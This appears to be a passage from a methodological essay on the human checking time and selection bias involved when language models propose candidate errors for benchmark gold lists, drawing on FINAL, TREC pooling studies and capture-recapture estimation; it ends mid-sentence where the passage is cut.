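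A project looking for hidden errors should count only the candidates that are real errors missing from the gold list. If 40% of the candidates are real but half of those are already on the list, each added error takes 10 minutes rather than 5. The time rises further if checkers wrongly reject some real errors. If they keep a share *k* of the real ones, each added error takes *t*/(*pk*). Peisakhovsky and colleagues report neither their hours nor the number of candidates, so we can't calculate this time for FINAL.

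### The cost of one more error

The earlier example of 1,000 claims, 50 of them errors, had a strict and a loose threshold for reporting a claim. The table adds a third threshold halfway between them. Its figures are based on the assumption that each check takes two minutes and checkers make no mistakes. The last two columns are calculated from unrounded counts.

| Threshold | Errors found | False alarms | Total checking time | Minutes per confirmed error | Minutes per additional error |
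|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (strict) | 25 | 63 | 2.9 hours | 7 | |
| 1.0 | 35 | 151 | 6.2 hours | 11 | 20 |
| 0.5 (loose) | 42 | 293 | 11.2 hours | 16 | 40 |

Going straight from the strict to the loose threshold takes 247 more checks, or 494 minutes, and adds 17 errors, so each additional error costs about 29 minutes. In general, if a looser prompt raises the number of candidates from *C*₁ to *C*₂ and the number of real errors from *E*₁ to *E*₂, the cost per additional error is

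*t* × (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*E*₂ − *E*₁)

The loose list averages only 16 minutes per error because it includes the 25 errors that the strict prompt would have found at 7 minutes each. A project willing to spend 20 minutes per error might choose the loose prompt based on this average, although the extra errors it finds take 29 minutes each.

The 29 minutes is also an average. The first ten or so additional errors took annotators about 20 minutes each, and the rest took about 40. At the loose threshold itself, each further error comes with about 28 false alarms and takes nearly an hour.

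### Why rare errors cost more

Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 claims are errors, and the model is as good as before at telling errors from correct claims. The loose threshold now catches about 8 errors and raises 305 false alarms, so annotators spend 75 minutes per confirmed error instead of 16. The number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all the claims were already correct, but the time spent checking them is now divided among far fewer confirmed errors.

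Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, tested error detection where errors are this rare. They searched 1,000 hospital radiology reports that the source database did not mark as erroneous for remaining mistakes, such as a finding on the wrong side of the body. They used o3, an OpenAI model, for most of the work.

The researchers compared three procedures. In the simplest, o3 found errors and ruled out false alarms in a single prompt. In the second, a small, cheap model first removed headers and other text that o3 might misread. The third also split o3's work into two prompts, one to list possible errors and one to re-examine them. Two physicians then checked every flagged report, and two radiologists made the final decision.

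| Procedure | Reports with a real error | False alarms | Precision | Model cost | Reviewer minutes per real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 12 | 179 | 6% | $9.72 | 16 |
| Cleaned report, single prompt | 13 | 151 | 8% | $6.85 | 13 |
| Cleaned report, separate verification | 14 | 74 | 16% | $5.57 | 6 |

The last column assumes that one reviewer spends a minute on each flagged report, and that time makes up almost all the cost of a false alarm. Kim and colleagues calculated costs for assumed, not measured, review times of 30, 60 and 120 seconds, using a radiologist's pay of $4.74 a minute. At 60 seconds, the most elaborate procedure would save about $497 per 1,000 reports compared with the simplest, with only about $4 of that coming from lower model costs.

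The saving may be smaller than it appears, because the verification step removed the false alarms that were easiest to reject, such as comparisons of statements about different body parts. Most of the remaining false alarms were objections to acceptable medical wording, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may take longer to judge. The result also depended on the model. When the smaller o4-mini replaced o3, precision fell to 8% and the procedure found 12 errors instead of 14.

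The most elaborate procedure found every error the other two found. But the reviewers read only flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors all three procedures missed.

### The cost of searching without suggestions

Unaided searching also takes longer per error when errors are rare. If a reader spends *s* minutes on each text, texts contain *e* errors on average, and the reader finds a share *r* of them, each error found takes *s*/(*er*) minutes. Someone who spent one minute on each of the 1,000 radiology reports and found all 14 known errors would spend 71 minutes per error. Checking o3's suggestions takes much less time per error found, even at a precision of 6%.

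Searching compares better when errors are common. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a benchmark of 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old models. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours annotating the responses, or about 6 minutes per response. One person annotated each response and another verified it, but it is unclear whether the 90 hours include the verification.

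The tasks were designed to make the models fail, and about 650 of the 900 responses had an error. The annotators therefore spent about 8 minutes per faulty response. At two minutes per check, filtering a model's candidates would take less time than this only if more than about 24% of them were real errors. The comparison is rough because the benchmark's main label records only whether a response is faulty, and some responses contain several errors. The 8-minute figure also comes from a first search, and a second reader who looks only for what the first one missed will usually find fewer errors per hour.

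Longer outputs take much more time to search:

- For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts each looked for failures in 289 records of AI agents at work. They needed about 31 minutes for records averaging 33 steps and 14 minutes for those averaging 8, or 346 hours in total.
- For *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators marked errors in 914 generated videos of robots. A single viewing and labelling pass took 5 minutes at the median but 8 on average, because a few long clips took up much of the time. The whole project took about 456 hours.

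In both projects, annotators had to follow a sequence of events and decide where it went wrong. A candidate that specifies the step or the moment could save them much of that work, but neither project measured how much effort it saved.

### How long checking takes

No published study seems to have timed people checking individual candidate errors in summaries, so the two minutes per check in the example is an assumption. If a check took four minutes, all the effort estimates would double. The closest measurements come from related tasks.

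*TRAIL* (2025), a benchmark of errors in records of AI agents, reports that annotating a record took 30 or 40 minutes, depending on the task. Four other people then verified the annotations. *MAADBench* (2026), which compares labelling costs across benchmarks, puts each of these rounds at 20 minutes, so the four together took at least twice as long as the annotation itself. *MAADBench* estimates the total cost at $38 per record, at a rate of $20 an hour.

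Software alarms can also take a long time to check. For *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers and reviewers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. A program there scans new code and raises an alarm wherever it detects a possible bug. The interviewees estimated that developers spend about 10 minutes on each alarm and that, if they dismiss it, another reviewer spends about 10 more.

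Other experiments compared how fast people label material with and without a model's suggestions. Suggestions reduced the time to label the opinions in a text from 35 to 24 seconds in *AnnoABSA* (2026), and the time to label a video from 190 to 146 seconds in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025). *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) found that suggestions saved only a little time when annotators marked the meaning of sentences, and concluded that speed was not the best reason to use them.

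Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions did not save annotators time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt from the New York conversations without suggestions, and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference, but the experiment provides no evidence that suggestions made the labelling itself faster.

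*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) comes closest to a recall-first search. GPT-4 marked possible errors in translations, with an emphasis on recall, and professional translators corrected the marks. The translators spent 52 seconds on each passage, compared with 58 seconds for translators who started from unmarked text. The finished passages had more than three times as many marked errors, and the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds.

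Some of those additional marks may not be real errors. GPT-4 proposed 1.5 per passage and the aided translators ended with 1.6, while unaided translators marked about 0.5. If anchoring led the aided translators to accept false alarms, the time per real error was more than 31 seconds.

### Cheaper checking and the errors it can lose

A project can reduce annotator effort by sending people fewer candidates or by making each one quicker to check, but either change can remove real errors that the recall-first prompt found.

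**Merging duplicates.** A project that runs a prompt several times can merge repeated candidates so that people check each error only once, but this risks merging two different errors. In the Philips summary, one candidate might quote "Amazon was investigated for a month and ordered by the police to cease operations" because the company is wrong, and another might quote the same words because the outcome is wrong. A program that merges candidates with the same quotation would lose one of these errors. It is safer to group such candidates on the screen and let the checker decide whether they describe the same error.

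A checker works faster if the prompt asks the model to quote the suspicious words and the relevant part of the source. Kim and colleagues' reviewers, for example, saw the flagged error beside the report with the model's reason, and could accept or reject it with one click. But the prompt shouldn't require a quotation from the source that contradicts the summary. The source about Philips never mentions a record, so a model required to quote a contradiction would have to leave that error out.

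If annotators check the most likely errors first, they can stop early and still find many of the errors. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, using two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. They checked 275 examples from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS by hand and found about 42% of the translations in each sample were wrong.

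A language model then judged each translation as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and proposed a new one unless it judged the old one correct. A simulated reviewer checked the uncertain cases first, then the incorrect ones, then the correct ones, and fixed every mistake. With Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, the share of correct translations reached 90% after the reviewer saw about 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS. Reaching the same share by reviewing the original translations in random order would have required checking 76% of them.

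Most of that reduction in effort comes from Gemma's own corrections, which went into the dataset without a human check, rather than from the ranking. Going from about 58% correct to 90% means fixing about 32% of the translations, and a reviewer who has seen only 5% or 20% of them can't fix that many. Filtering that requires a person to approve every new entry would reduce effort much less.

Finding the errors that Gemma missed would also take a lot of reviewing. Gemma labeled about half of the translations correct, and more than 97% of those labels were right. A reviewer who continued into this group would need more than 33 checks for each remaining error. Real reviewers, unlike the simulated one, also make mistakes.

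In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) ranked test questions by how models had scored on them, without having a model check the questions for errors. They looked for questions that strong models tended to get wrong and weaker ones right, since this often means that the question is ambiguous, the answer key is wrong or the automatic grader rejects correct answers. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the ranking worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed.

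At that precision, each flawed question takes about 1.2 checks to find. But that figure is for the top of one list, and the method found fewer flaws per check further down. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had 88 known flawed questions in the version they used. Even if every check found a flaw, fifty checks would find only 57% of them. The ranking also led the expert to 16 flawed questions that an earlier revision had missed, so the count of 88 was too low.

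Truong and colleagues found that different statistics flagged different flawed questions. Reviewing only the questions that all of their statistics flagged found more flaws per check at first, but reviewing every question that any of them flagged found more flaws in total. Annotators face the same choice when candidates come from several runs of a prompt. A candidate that appears in every run is more likely to be real, but the errors that people and models both tend to miss may appear in only one run.

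**Skipping texts without candidates.** Zouhar and colleagues calculated that skipping passages in which GPT-4 marked no errors would save about 24% of the budget and barely change the ranking of the translation systems. But translators marked at least one error in 12% of those passages, and a gold list would be missing those errors.

### Automatic verifiers

Another model can also reject false positives before annotators see the list. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which looks for mistakes in published AI papers, uses one model to find them and a second to remove false positives. A verifier like this costs little to run, but annotators never see the real errors it rejects.

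The Tencent study shows how to weigh the saving against the loss. It covers 433 alarms, 105 of them real bugs and 328 false. If a real bug takes 10 minutes to check and a false alarm takes 20, checking them all by hand takes about 127 hours, or 72 minutes per real bug. The best of several verifiers that Du and colleagues tested combined a language model with an analysis of whether the program could ever reach the suspected bug. They ran it with different language models, and the table applies the same checking times to two of them.

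| Verifier | Real bugs kept | False alarms left | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 328 | 127 hours |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 92 | 20 | 22 hours |
| With GPT-4o | 79 | 7 | 16 hours |

The verifier with Claude Opus 4 saves 105 hours and loses 13 bugs, or about 8 hours saved for each bug lost. Many projects would accept that. Switching to GPT-4o saves only about 6 more hours and loses another 13 bugs, or about half an hour saved for each additional bug lost. The paper reports 93% accuracy for both versions because most of the alarms are false, and rejecting a false alarm raises accuracy as much as keeping a real bug.

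### When to stop loosening the prompt

A project should loosen its prompt until finding one more error takes more checking time than the error is worth. This is the condition in Trębacz and colleagues' formula, with the value of an error expressed in minutes of checking. One way to set that value is to estimate how long it would take to find another error by other means. If a second reader needs 6 minutes per summary and finds a new error in one summary out of ten, each new error takes an hour to find that way, so it makes no sense to spend more than an hour finding one through the model.

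The project can then proceed in small steps:

1. Run a slightly looser prompt on the same texts and set aside the candidates that the previous prompt already produced.
2. Check a random sample of the remaining candidates.
3. Divide the minutes per check by the share of the sample that is both real and new.
4. If the result is below the limit, check the rest and loosen the prompt again. Otherwise, return to the previous prompt.

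If each check takes two minutes and the limit is 30 minutes per new error, at least one candidate in 15 has to be a new error. In the example with 1,000 claims, going straight from the strict to the loose threshold takes 29 minutes per additional error, which is within the limit. But moving from the strict to the middle threshold takes 20 minutes per additional error, and moving from the middle to the loose takes 40, so the project should stop near the middle threshold.

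The sample has to be fairly large. If 7% of the new candidates are real, a sample of 100 could easily contain from 2 to 12 real errors, so the estimated annotator time per real error could range from 17 to 100 minutes. When the estimate is close to the limit, it is worth checking more candidates before deciding, and any real errors found still go into the gold list.

Checkers' mistakes are another reason, besides time, to stop loosening the prompt. If checkers wrongly accept 5% of false alarms, the strict list in the example puts about 3 false entries into the benchmark and the loose one about 15, so the looser prompt would add about 12 false entries along with at most 17 real errors. Checkers may also grow careless or too quick to reject when nearly everything they see is a false alarm. If they start to misjudge planted candidates, the project should stop loosening the prompt.

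## What the benchmark inherits from the model that proposed the candidates

Even if checkers never made a mistake, the gold list would depend on the model that proposed the candidates. Checkers judge only what has been flagged, and everything else in an output counts as correct by default. The list therefore over-represents the errors that the proposing model tends to detect. This selection effect is separate from anchoring, because it doesn't require anyone to accept a wrong suggestion.

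### How correct additions can make a benchmark less fair

Suppose a set of summaries has ten real errors, and human readers list four of them. A model then proposes candidates. The checkers confirm three more real errors and reject every false alarm, but three errors are still hidden.

Two detectors each report six errors, five of which are real. Both catch the same two of the four errors that readers found. Detector A, which resembles the proposing model, also finds the three errors that model added to the benchmark, while Detector B finds three others that are still hidden.

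| Gold list | A: precision | A: recall | B: precision | B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The readers' four errors | 33% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| The same four and the model's three | 83% | 71% | 33% | 29% |
| All ten real errors | 83% | 50% | 83% | 50% |

Detectors A and B are equally good, and they scored equally on the readers' short list. The longer list is more complete, and every entry on it is correct, but it makes A look far better than B. Three of B's four apparent false alarms are real errors that nobody has listed.

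Real detectors overlap more in the errors they find than these two do, so the difference would usually be smaller. It would also largely disappear if the proposing model missed errors at random rather than in a pattern, because no detector would then be especially good at finding the missed ones.

### The errors that GPT-4o tends to miss

The errors that models miss in FINAL do seem to follow a pattern. Peisakhovsky and colleagues took a random sample of 150 listed errors that GPT-4o had missed as a detector. Of these, 102 (68%) were true facts that the article didn't contain, like the name Ryugu in a summary of an article that mentions only "an asteroid". Another 17 were false additions, as if the summary had named the asteroid Bennu instead. The rest distorted something in the article, such as by saying that a spacecraft "will return" samples it had already returned. True additions were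 also the most common kind of missed error for the other three models.

The 68% doesn't establish a blind spot by itself. If true additions make up about two thirds of the errors in FINAL, a model that missed errors at random would produce the same figure. Two further tests of GPT-4o provide better evidence.

One test examined whether GPT-4o had already learned the added facts. For each fact, an annotator wrote a question, based only on the article, to which the fact was the answer. For example, if a summary adds the date of the first walk on the Moon, the question asks for that date. The researchers gave GPT-4o the question and answer and asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. They did this ten times with the two options in each order, in case the order affected the response. P(True), the average probability of "correct", was close to 1 for most of the true additions. GPT-4o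 therefore mostly classified these facts as correct, although a good guess could also produce a high value.

In the other test, annotators replaced the true additions with similar but false ones. If a summary correctly placed a protest in London and the article gave no location, they might change London to another British city. GPT-4o detected 88.1% of these false versions. The article supported neither version, so a model that only compared the summary with the article would have had no basis for treating them differently. GPT-4o seems to have accepted some unsupported claims because they matched its background knowledge.

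The 88.1% probably overstates the effect of the replacement. GPT-4o had missed all of the original errors once, and it would have caught some of them by chance on a second attempt at the unchanged summaries. The paper doesn't report such an attempt, but GPT-4o's recall on FINAL was only about 50% with its better prompts, so chance can hardly explain most of the result.

All of this concerns GPT-4o as an ordinary detector. We can reasonably infer that its recall-first run had the same weakness, because the same model with the same knowledge would probably propose too few true additions. But nobody has sorted that run's candidates by kind to confirm this.

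The recall-first prompt may have reduced the problem. The worked example it gave GPT-4o, about a house fire, included a true addition labeled as an error. The addition was "east London", and the fire was in Forest Gate, which is in east London. The prompt also described every summary as faulty. And the 102 missed errors may include some that the recall-first run had found.

If the weakness persisted, true additions make up a larger share of the errors still hidden in FINAL than of the errors people originally missed. Suppose people had missed 100 errors, 60 of them true additions. If GPT-4o proposed 40% of the true additions and 80% of the others, and the checkers kept them all, the gold list would gain 56 errors. Of the 44 still hidden, 36 (82%) would be true additions. A detector that compared every word with the article, regardless of what it knew about the world, would report many of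 these, and its measured precision would fall because they aren't on the gold list.

Using a different proposing model might not help much, since true additions were the most common misses for all four models. People catch some of them, as the DeFacto worker did in objecting to the title *Planet Earth II*, which was correct.

### New runs scored against old labels

Cecil and Freedman most directly measured the advantage a model gains from supplying candidates. One run of GPT-5 had helped select the sections that experts and fact-checkers judged for MDHJudgments. The researchers then ran GPT-5 nine more times with the same prompt, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times. They scored these runs against the existing labels, and nobody adjudicated the new reports.

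| Output | Expert labels: precision | Expert labels: recall | Fact-checkers' labels: precision | Fact-checkers' labels: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, the run that supplied candidates | 90% | 71% | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5, median of nine new runs | 82% | 67% | 81% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, median of nine runs | 83% | 59% | 81% | 65% |

GPT-5's precision probably dropped because the adjudicators had ruled on the original run's reports but not on the new ones. The nine new runs used the same model and prompt, and their precision on the expert labels was always between 81% and 83%, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain the drop.

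For every 100 errors in the expert labels, the original run found 71 and raised about 8 false alarms. A typical new run found 67 and raised about 15. Some of the extra seven false alarms are probably real errors that no one has judged. The experts confirmed at least 84% of the sections that only the original run had flagged. If they confirmed the extra seven at that rate, the new runs' precision would be about 89%, almost the same as the original's. They might confirm fewer, because a report that appears in only some runs is probably less reliable.

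The missing judgements are enough to reverse the comparison between GPT-5 and human annotators. Individual annotators had a precision of 87% on the expert labels. GPT-5's precision is higher than theirs if experts have ruled on its reports (90%) and lower if they haven't (82%). The annotators had also helped to select the sections for adjudication, so their 87% has the same advantage as GPT-5's 90%.

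Gemini is harder to compare with GPT-5. Its recall on the expert labels is 12 points below the original GPT-5 run's, but only 8 points below that of the new runs. Those 8 points may reflect a real difference in ability, or they may arise because the new GPT-5 runs flagged many of the same sections as the original run, whose reports shaped the labels. Cecil and Freedman mention this possibility. They also used one prompt for both models, and it may suit GPT-5 better. To separate these causes, experts would have to judge the sections that only Gemini flagged and those that only the new GPT-5 runs flagged.

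Gemini found about three times as many of the errors as an individual annotator, whose recall was around 20%. This result doesn't depend on what the benchmark inherits from the model that proposed the candidates, because Gemini supplied none of them.

### The same problem in tests of search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied this kind of bias since the 1990s. A test collection consists of documents, topics to search for, and a list of the documents relevant to each topic. Nobody can judge every document for every topic, so TREC's assessors judge only a pool of the highest-ranked documents from many search systems. A document outside the pool counts as irrelevant. A relevant document that no system retrieved corresponds to a hidden error, and a new search system gets no credit for finding it.

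In *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, Zobel (1998) concluded that TREC had probably missed many relevant documents. Measured recall was therefore too high, but comparisons between systems still appeared reliable.

Researchers test this by leaving out one participant at a time. They delete the relevant documents that only this participant's systems retrieved, as if the participant were a newcomer, and then score those systems again. A large drop means a real newcomer would get an unfairly low score. For TREC-8, a collection from 1999, the scores of fully automatic systems hardly changed. The scores of searches with human help changed most, because those searches had found most of the relevant documents that nobody else found.

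If the errors that only GPT-5 had flagged were removed from MDHJudgments, at most about 203 of GPT-5's 592 reports would match a listed error, a precision of 34% instead of 90%. That is far below the new runs' 82%, but those runs lost credit only for reports that differed from the original run's. Gemini's 83% also depends on GPT-5, which supplied many of the errors that Gemini gets credit for finding. Candidates from one model can thus raise other models' scores too, though probably less than they raise its own.

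#### When the effect is small

In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) ran three neural search systems and two traditional ones on TREC-8, more than twenty years after it was built. They pooled the results with those of 52 old runs that had not contributed to the original pool, and assessors judged the 3,842 documents that no one had judged before. The assessors didn't know which system had retrieved each document.

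Only 158 of the documents (4%) were relevant. The researchers then ranked 134 runs with the old list and with the expanded one. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.99 for both measures they used. The neural systems had found too few new relevant documents to change the overall ranking much. Results on individual topics could still be misleading. On one topic, a neural system rose 53 places with the expanded list.

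They also removed the 1,131 relevant documents that only human-assisted searches had found. The newer runs recovered fewer than 100 of them. The list had lost about a fifth of its relevant documents, but tau was still at least 0.98. An incomplete list can therefore still be used to rank systems well, even when most of the missing documents are ones that automatic systems fail to find.

#### When the effect is large

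In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) got a very different result for pools that contained only the top ten documents from each system. They built pools from half of the traditional systems in a 2019 TREC evaluation and used them to rank the neural systems and the remaining traditional ones. Tau with the official ranking was 0.68 on a measure of the quality of the first ten results, but −0.19, slightly worse than random, on a measure that depends only on the position of the first relevant result. Pools from half of the neural systems gave tau values of 0.85 and 0.84 on the same two measures.

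Part of that contrast comes from the number of systems, because the evaluation had only 11 traditional runs to pool, compared with 27 neural ones. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that larger and more varied pools might have been more reliable. Voorhees and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two studies to the quality of the pools, since TREC-8 pooled the top 100 documents from 71 varied runs.

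Results can also differ between collections built in the same way. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) left out one family of systems at a time from pools built with 11 search systems. GPT-4.1, rather than people, judged the documents. Leaving out a family's documents reversed the order of two systems in 10 cases on a collection about COVID-19, 8 on a collection of financial questions, 1 on a collection of financial documents, and none on a collection of general questions. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lack of reversals on the general questions to the families retrieving more of the same documents.

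Fact extraction is a closer parallel to error detection than search is. Systems extract facts about people and organizations from a large set of texts, and assessors judge the pooled results. Chaganty, Paranjape and colleagues write in *Importance sampling for unbiased on-demand evaluation of knowledge base population* that a new system loses points for a correct fact that no earlier system reported, which causes "significant bias against new systems". Min, Freedman (later a co-author of the MDHJudgments paper) and colleagues describe this pooling bias as well known to participants in one such series of evaluations.

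FINAL resembles a shallow pool in that only one DeFacto worker and one model supplied candidates for most summaries. But a one-sentence summary contains only a few claims that could be wrong, whereas TREC-8 has about half a million documents. One model may therefore cover a much larger share of the possible errors than one search system covers of the relevant documents. We can't tell from the search studies whether the small number of sources or the small number of claims matters more.

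### GPT-4o's three roles in FINAL

GPT-4o was one of the four detectors tested on FINAL, but it also proposed the benchmark's candidates and matched every detector's reports with the gold list, and either of those roles could raise its score.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had the best F1 score, 0.67 against GPT-4o's 0.59. Any advantage from proposing candidates should have worked against Claude, so its first place is fairly reliable and its true lead may be larger.

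GPT-4o's second place is less certain, because Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.57) and Llama 3.1 (0.56) were close behind. The errors added in phase 2 make up between 24% and 30% of the gold list, depending on how many errors the researchers dropped along with the undecidable summaries. If GPT-4o's recall on those errors was 20 points higher because it had proposed them, its overall recall would be 5 or 6 points higher, which could account for its entire lead over Gemini and Llama.

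The scores from the prompt with worked examples are more suspicious. This prompt shares two of its three examples with the recall-first prompt, so GPT-4o's reports should resemble its earlier candidates most closely here. GPT-4o had the highest recall of the four models with this prompt, 0.56 against 0.48 for the next best, and narrowly the best F1 score, 0.57 against Claude's 0.56. With step-by-step reasoning, it had the lowest recall of the four. An advantage from having proposed the candidates would produce this pattern, but the examples may also just have suited GPT-4o.

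As the judge, GPT-4o could favour its own reports if it recognized its own way of describing errors. Entries that began as its candidates may also keep some of its wording, which would make its later reports easier to match. The human check of the judge found few mistakes, but it averaged its figures over all four models, so they could hide a small difference between GPT-4o and the others. The effect on the scores would be modest. If the judge missed 5% fewer of GPT-4o's correct matches than of the other models', GPT-4o's recall of 0.51 would be less than 3 points too high relative to theirs.

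Reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each detector would show whether it favours GPT-4o. Repeating the judgements with a different model would be another test. Nelson and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat GPT-4.1's relevance judgements of 18,870 search results. The two models disagreed on 27% of individual results, but on the main measures they agreed on which of two systems was better in 89% of comparisons. Judging relevance is a different task from matching error descriptions, but the same procedure would work for FINAL.

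### Scoring with and without the added errors

The researchers could test GPT-4o's advantage by calculating each model's recall separately for the errors from phase 1 and those added in phase 2. This would need no further annotation if they kept the annotators' marks showing which candidates were new.

The published totals are compatible with very different results on the two groups of errors. GPT-4o's overall recall of 0.51 could come from 0.51 on both groups or, if the added errors are 24% of the list, from 0.45 on the phase 1 errors and 0.70 on the added ones. With the same split, Claude's 0.67 could come from 0.68 on the phase 1 errors and 0.64 on the added ones. With those invented figures, GPT-4o would do 25 points better on the added errors and Claude 4 points worse, which would be strong evidence that GPT-4o benefits from having proposed them.

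The comparison with the other models is essential because the added errors might be easier for any detector to find. They might also be easier for language models in general, since a language model found them. Testing a different kind of detector, such as a program that only checks names and numbers against the article, would help show whether this is the case.

Precision needs more care, and the researchers should ignore reports that match an added error, so that these count neither for nor against the detector. If they only deleted the added errors from the gold list, every correct report of one would become a false alarm. They could also rank the detectors using the list with and without the added errors, as Voorhees and colleagues did for search systems, and see whether the order changes.

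This test only covers errors that someone has already listed, so it can't detect unfairness toward a model that finds errors both the DeFacto workers and GPT-4o missed. That unfairness grows as detectors improve. A perfect detector would report every real error, so its measured precision would equal the share of real errors that the gold list contains. If the list had 80% of them, it would score 80% for precision, 100% for recall and 0.89 for F1. A detector that reported 95% of the listed errors and nothing else would have an F1 of 0.97. To correct this, people would have to check the new detectors' reports that don't match the list, as TREC's assessors did with the documents that the neural systems retrieved.

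## How to estimate and reduce the errors still missed

A count of 500 confirmed errors doesn't show whether a project missed 50 or 5,000. The checkers read only the candidates, so the share they accept measures the model's precision. Recall also depends on the errors nobody proposed, which the checkers never see.

Cecil and Freedman acknowledge this limit. Their adjudicators judged disputed sections instead of a random sample, so GPT-5's recall of 71% covers only errors that the annotators or GPT-5 had found. Nahum and colleagues give only lower bounds for the share of wrong labels in their full datasets, from 3% in PAWS to 15.8% in BEGIN, because nobody reviewed the labels that the models agreed with.

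To estimate how many errors it missed, a project needs more than the filtering results. It can compare two independent searches, audit a random sample of the unflagged text, or plant errors and count how many the procedure finds.

### Comparing two independent searches

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then catching a second group. If many animals in the second group have marks, the population is probably small. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for errors if two searchers look for them without seeing each other's results.

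Let *n*₁ be the number of errors that people found, *n*₂ the number of the model's candidates that checkers confirmed, and *m* the number of errors on both lists. The estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose people find 30 errors, checkers confirm 40 of the model's candidates, and 20 errors are on both lists. The model found 20 of the people's 30 errors, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all errors, the estimated total is 60 (30 × 40 / 20). The two lists contain 50 different errors, so about 10 remain unseen.

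The formula assumes that the errors one searcher finds are no more likely than other errors to be found by the second. The table shows what happens when this is false. In each case there are 100 real errors and each searcher finds 50 of them.

| How the searchers differ | Found by both | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They find errors independently | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Both find 90% of the 50 easy errors and 10% of the 50 hard ones | 41 | 59 | 61 |
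| Each finds 90% of one half of the errors and 10% of the other half | 9 | 91 | 278 |

When both searchers notice the same easy errors, their lists overlap so much that the search looks almost complete. The estimate is that two errors are still missing, when the real number is 41. Searchers who specialize in different kinds of errors produce lists that overlap less, which makes the estimate too high.

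Capture-recapture can greatly underestimate how many errors reviewers missed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The reviewers were a fresh session of the same model and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In one run, one reviewer found 56 of the 150 errors and the other found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85. Capture-recapture estimates a total of about 102 from these counts, which would leave 17 errors unseen, but the reviewers had missed 65.

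#### Experience from software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture for decades to decide whether a document needs another inspection. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the method on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight software professionals had read each document, and the researchers calculated estimates for many smaller groups of them. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. A benchmark with one human reader and one model has only two inspectors, so its estimates may be inaccurate too.

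Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows for some errors being harder to find than others. Its simplest form is the number of different errors found plus (*k* − 1)/*k* of those that only one searcher found, where *k* is the number of searchers. For Song's two reviewers, this gives 85 + 50/2 = 110, which is closer to 150 than 102 is, but still much too low.

Another correction is to separate the errors that many readers found from those that few found, and estimate each group separately. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, tested this on text with planted spelling and grammar mistakes. Briand and colleagues report that one way of dividing the errors gave better estimates that were still too low, while another gave estimates that were too high.

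Naturally occurring errors cause similar problems. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used requirements documents from a student software project, and its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. They were still useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again. For a benchmark, a large estimate of unseen errors is a good reason to keep searching, but a small one is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

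#### Matching the two lists

The estimate also depends on recognizing when both lists contain the same error. If the checkers in the first example recognized only 15 of the 20 shared errors, the estimated total would rise from 60 to 80. Biologists have the same problem when they identify animals from genetic samples. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that a faulty reading creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, which raises the population estimate. False entries on either list also raise the estimate, so people should check the human finds as well as the model's.

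Peisakhovsky and colleagues could make this estimate for FINAL if they kept their annotators' marks, which show how many of GPT-4o's candidates were already listed. The number of unseen errors is

(errors only people found × errors only the model found) / errors both found

If phase 2 added about 640 errors to about 1,490 existing ones, and GPT-4o had rediscovered 60% of the existing ones, about 430 errors would still be missing. At 80%, about 160 would still be missing. Both figures would be too low if people and GPT-4o tend to miss the same errors.

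### Auditing a random sample

An audit can estimate the missed errors without assuming that searchers find errors independently. The project draws a random sample of the items, such as single claims, that nobody flagged, and experts search them thoroughly. The share of sampled items with an error estimates the share among all unflagged items.

Finding no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If a share *p* of the unflagged items contain an error, the probability that a random sample of *n* items has none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

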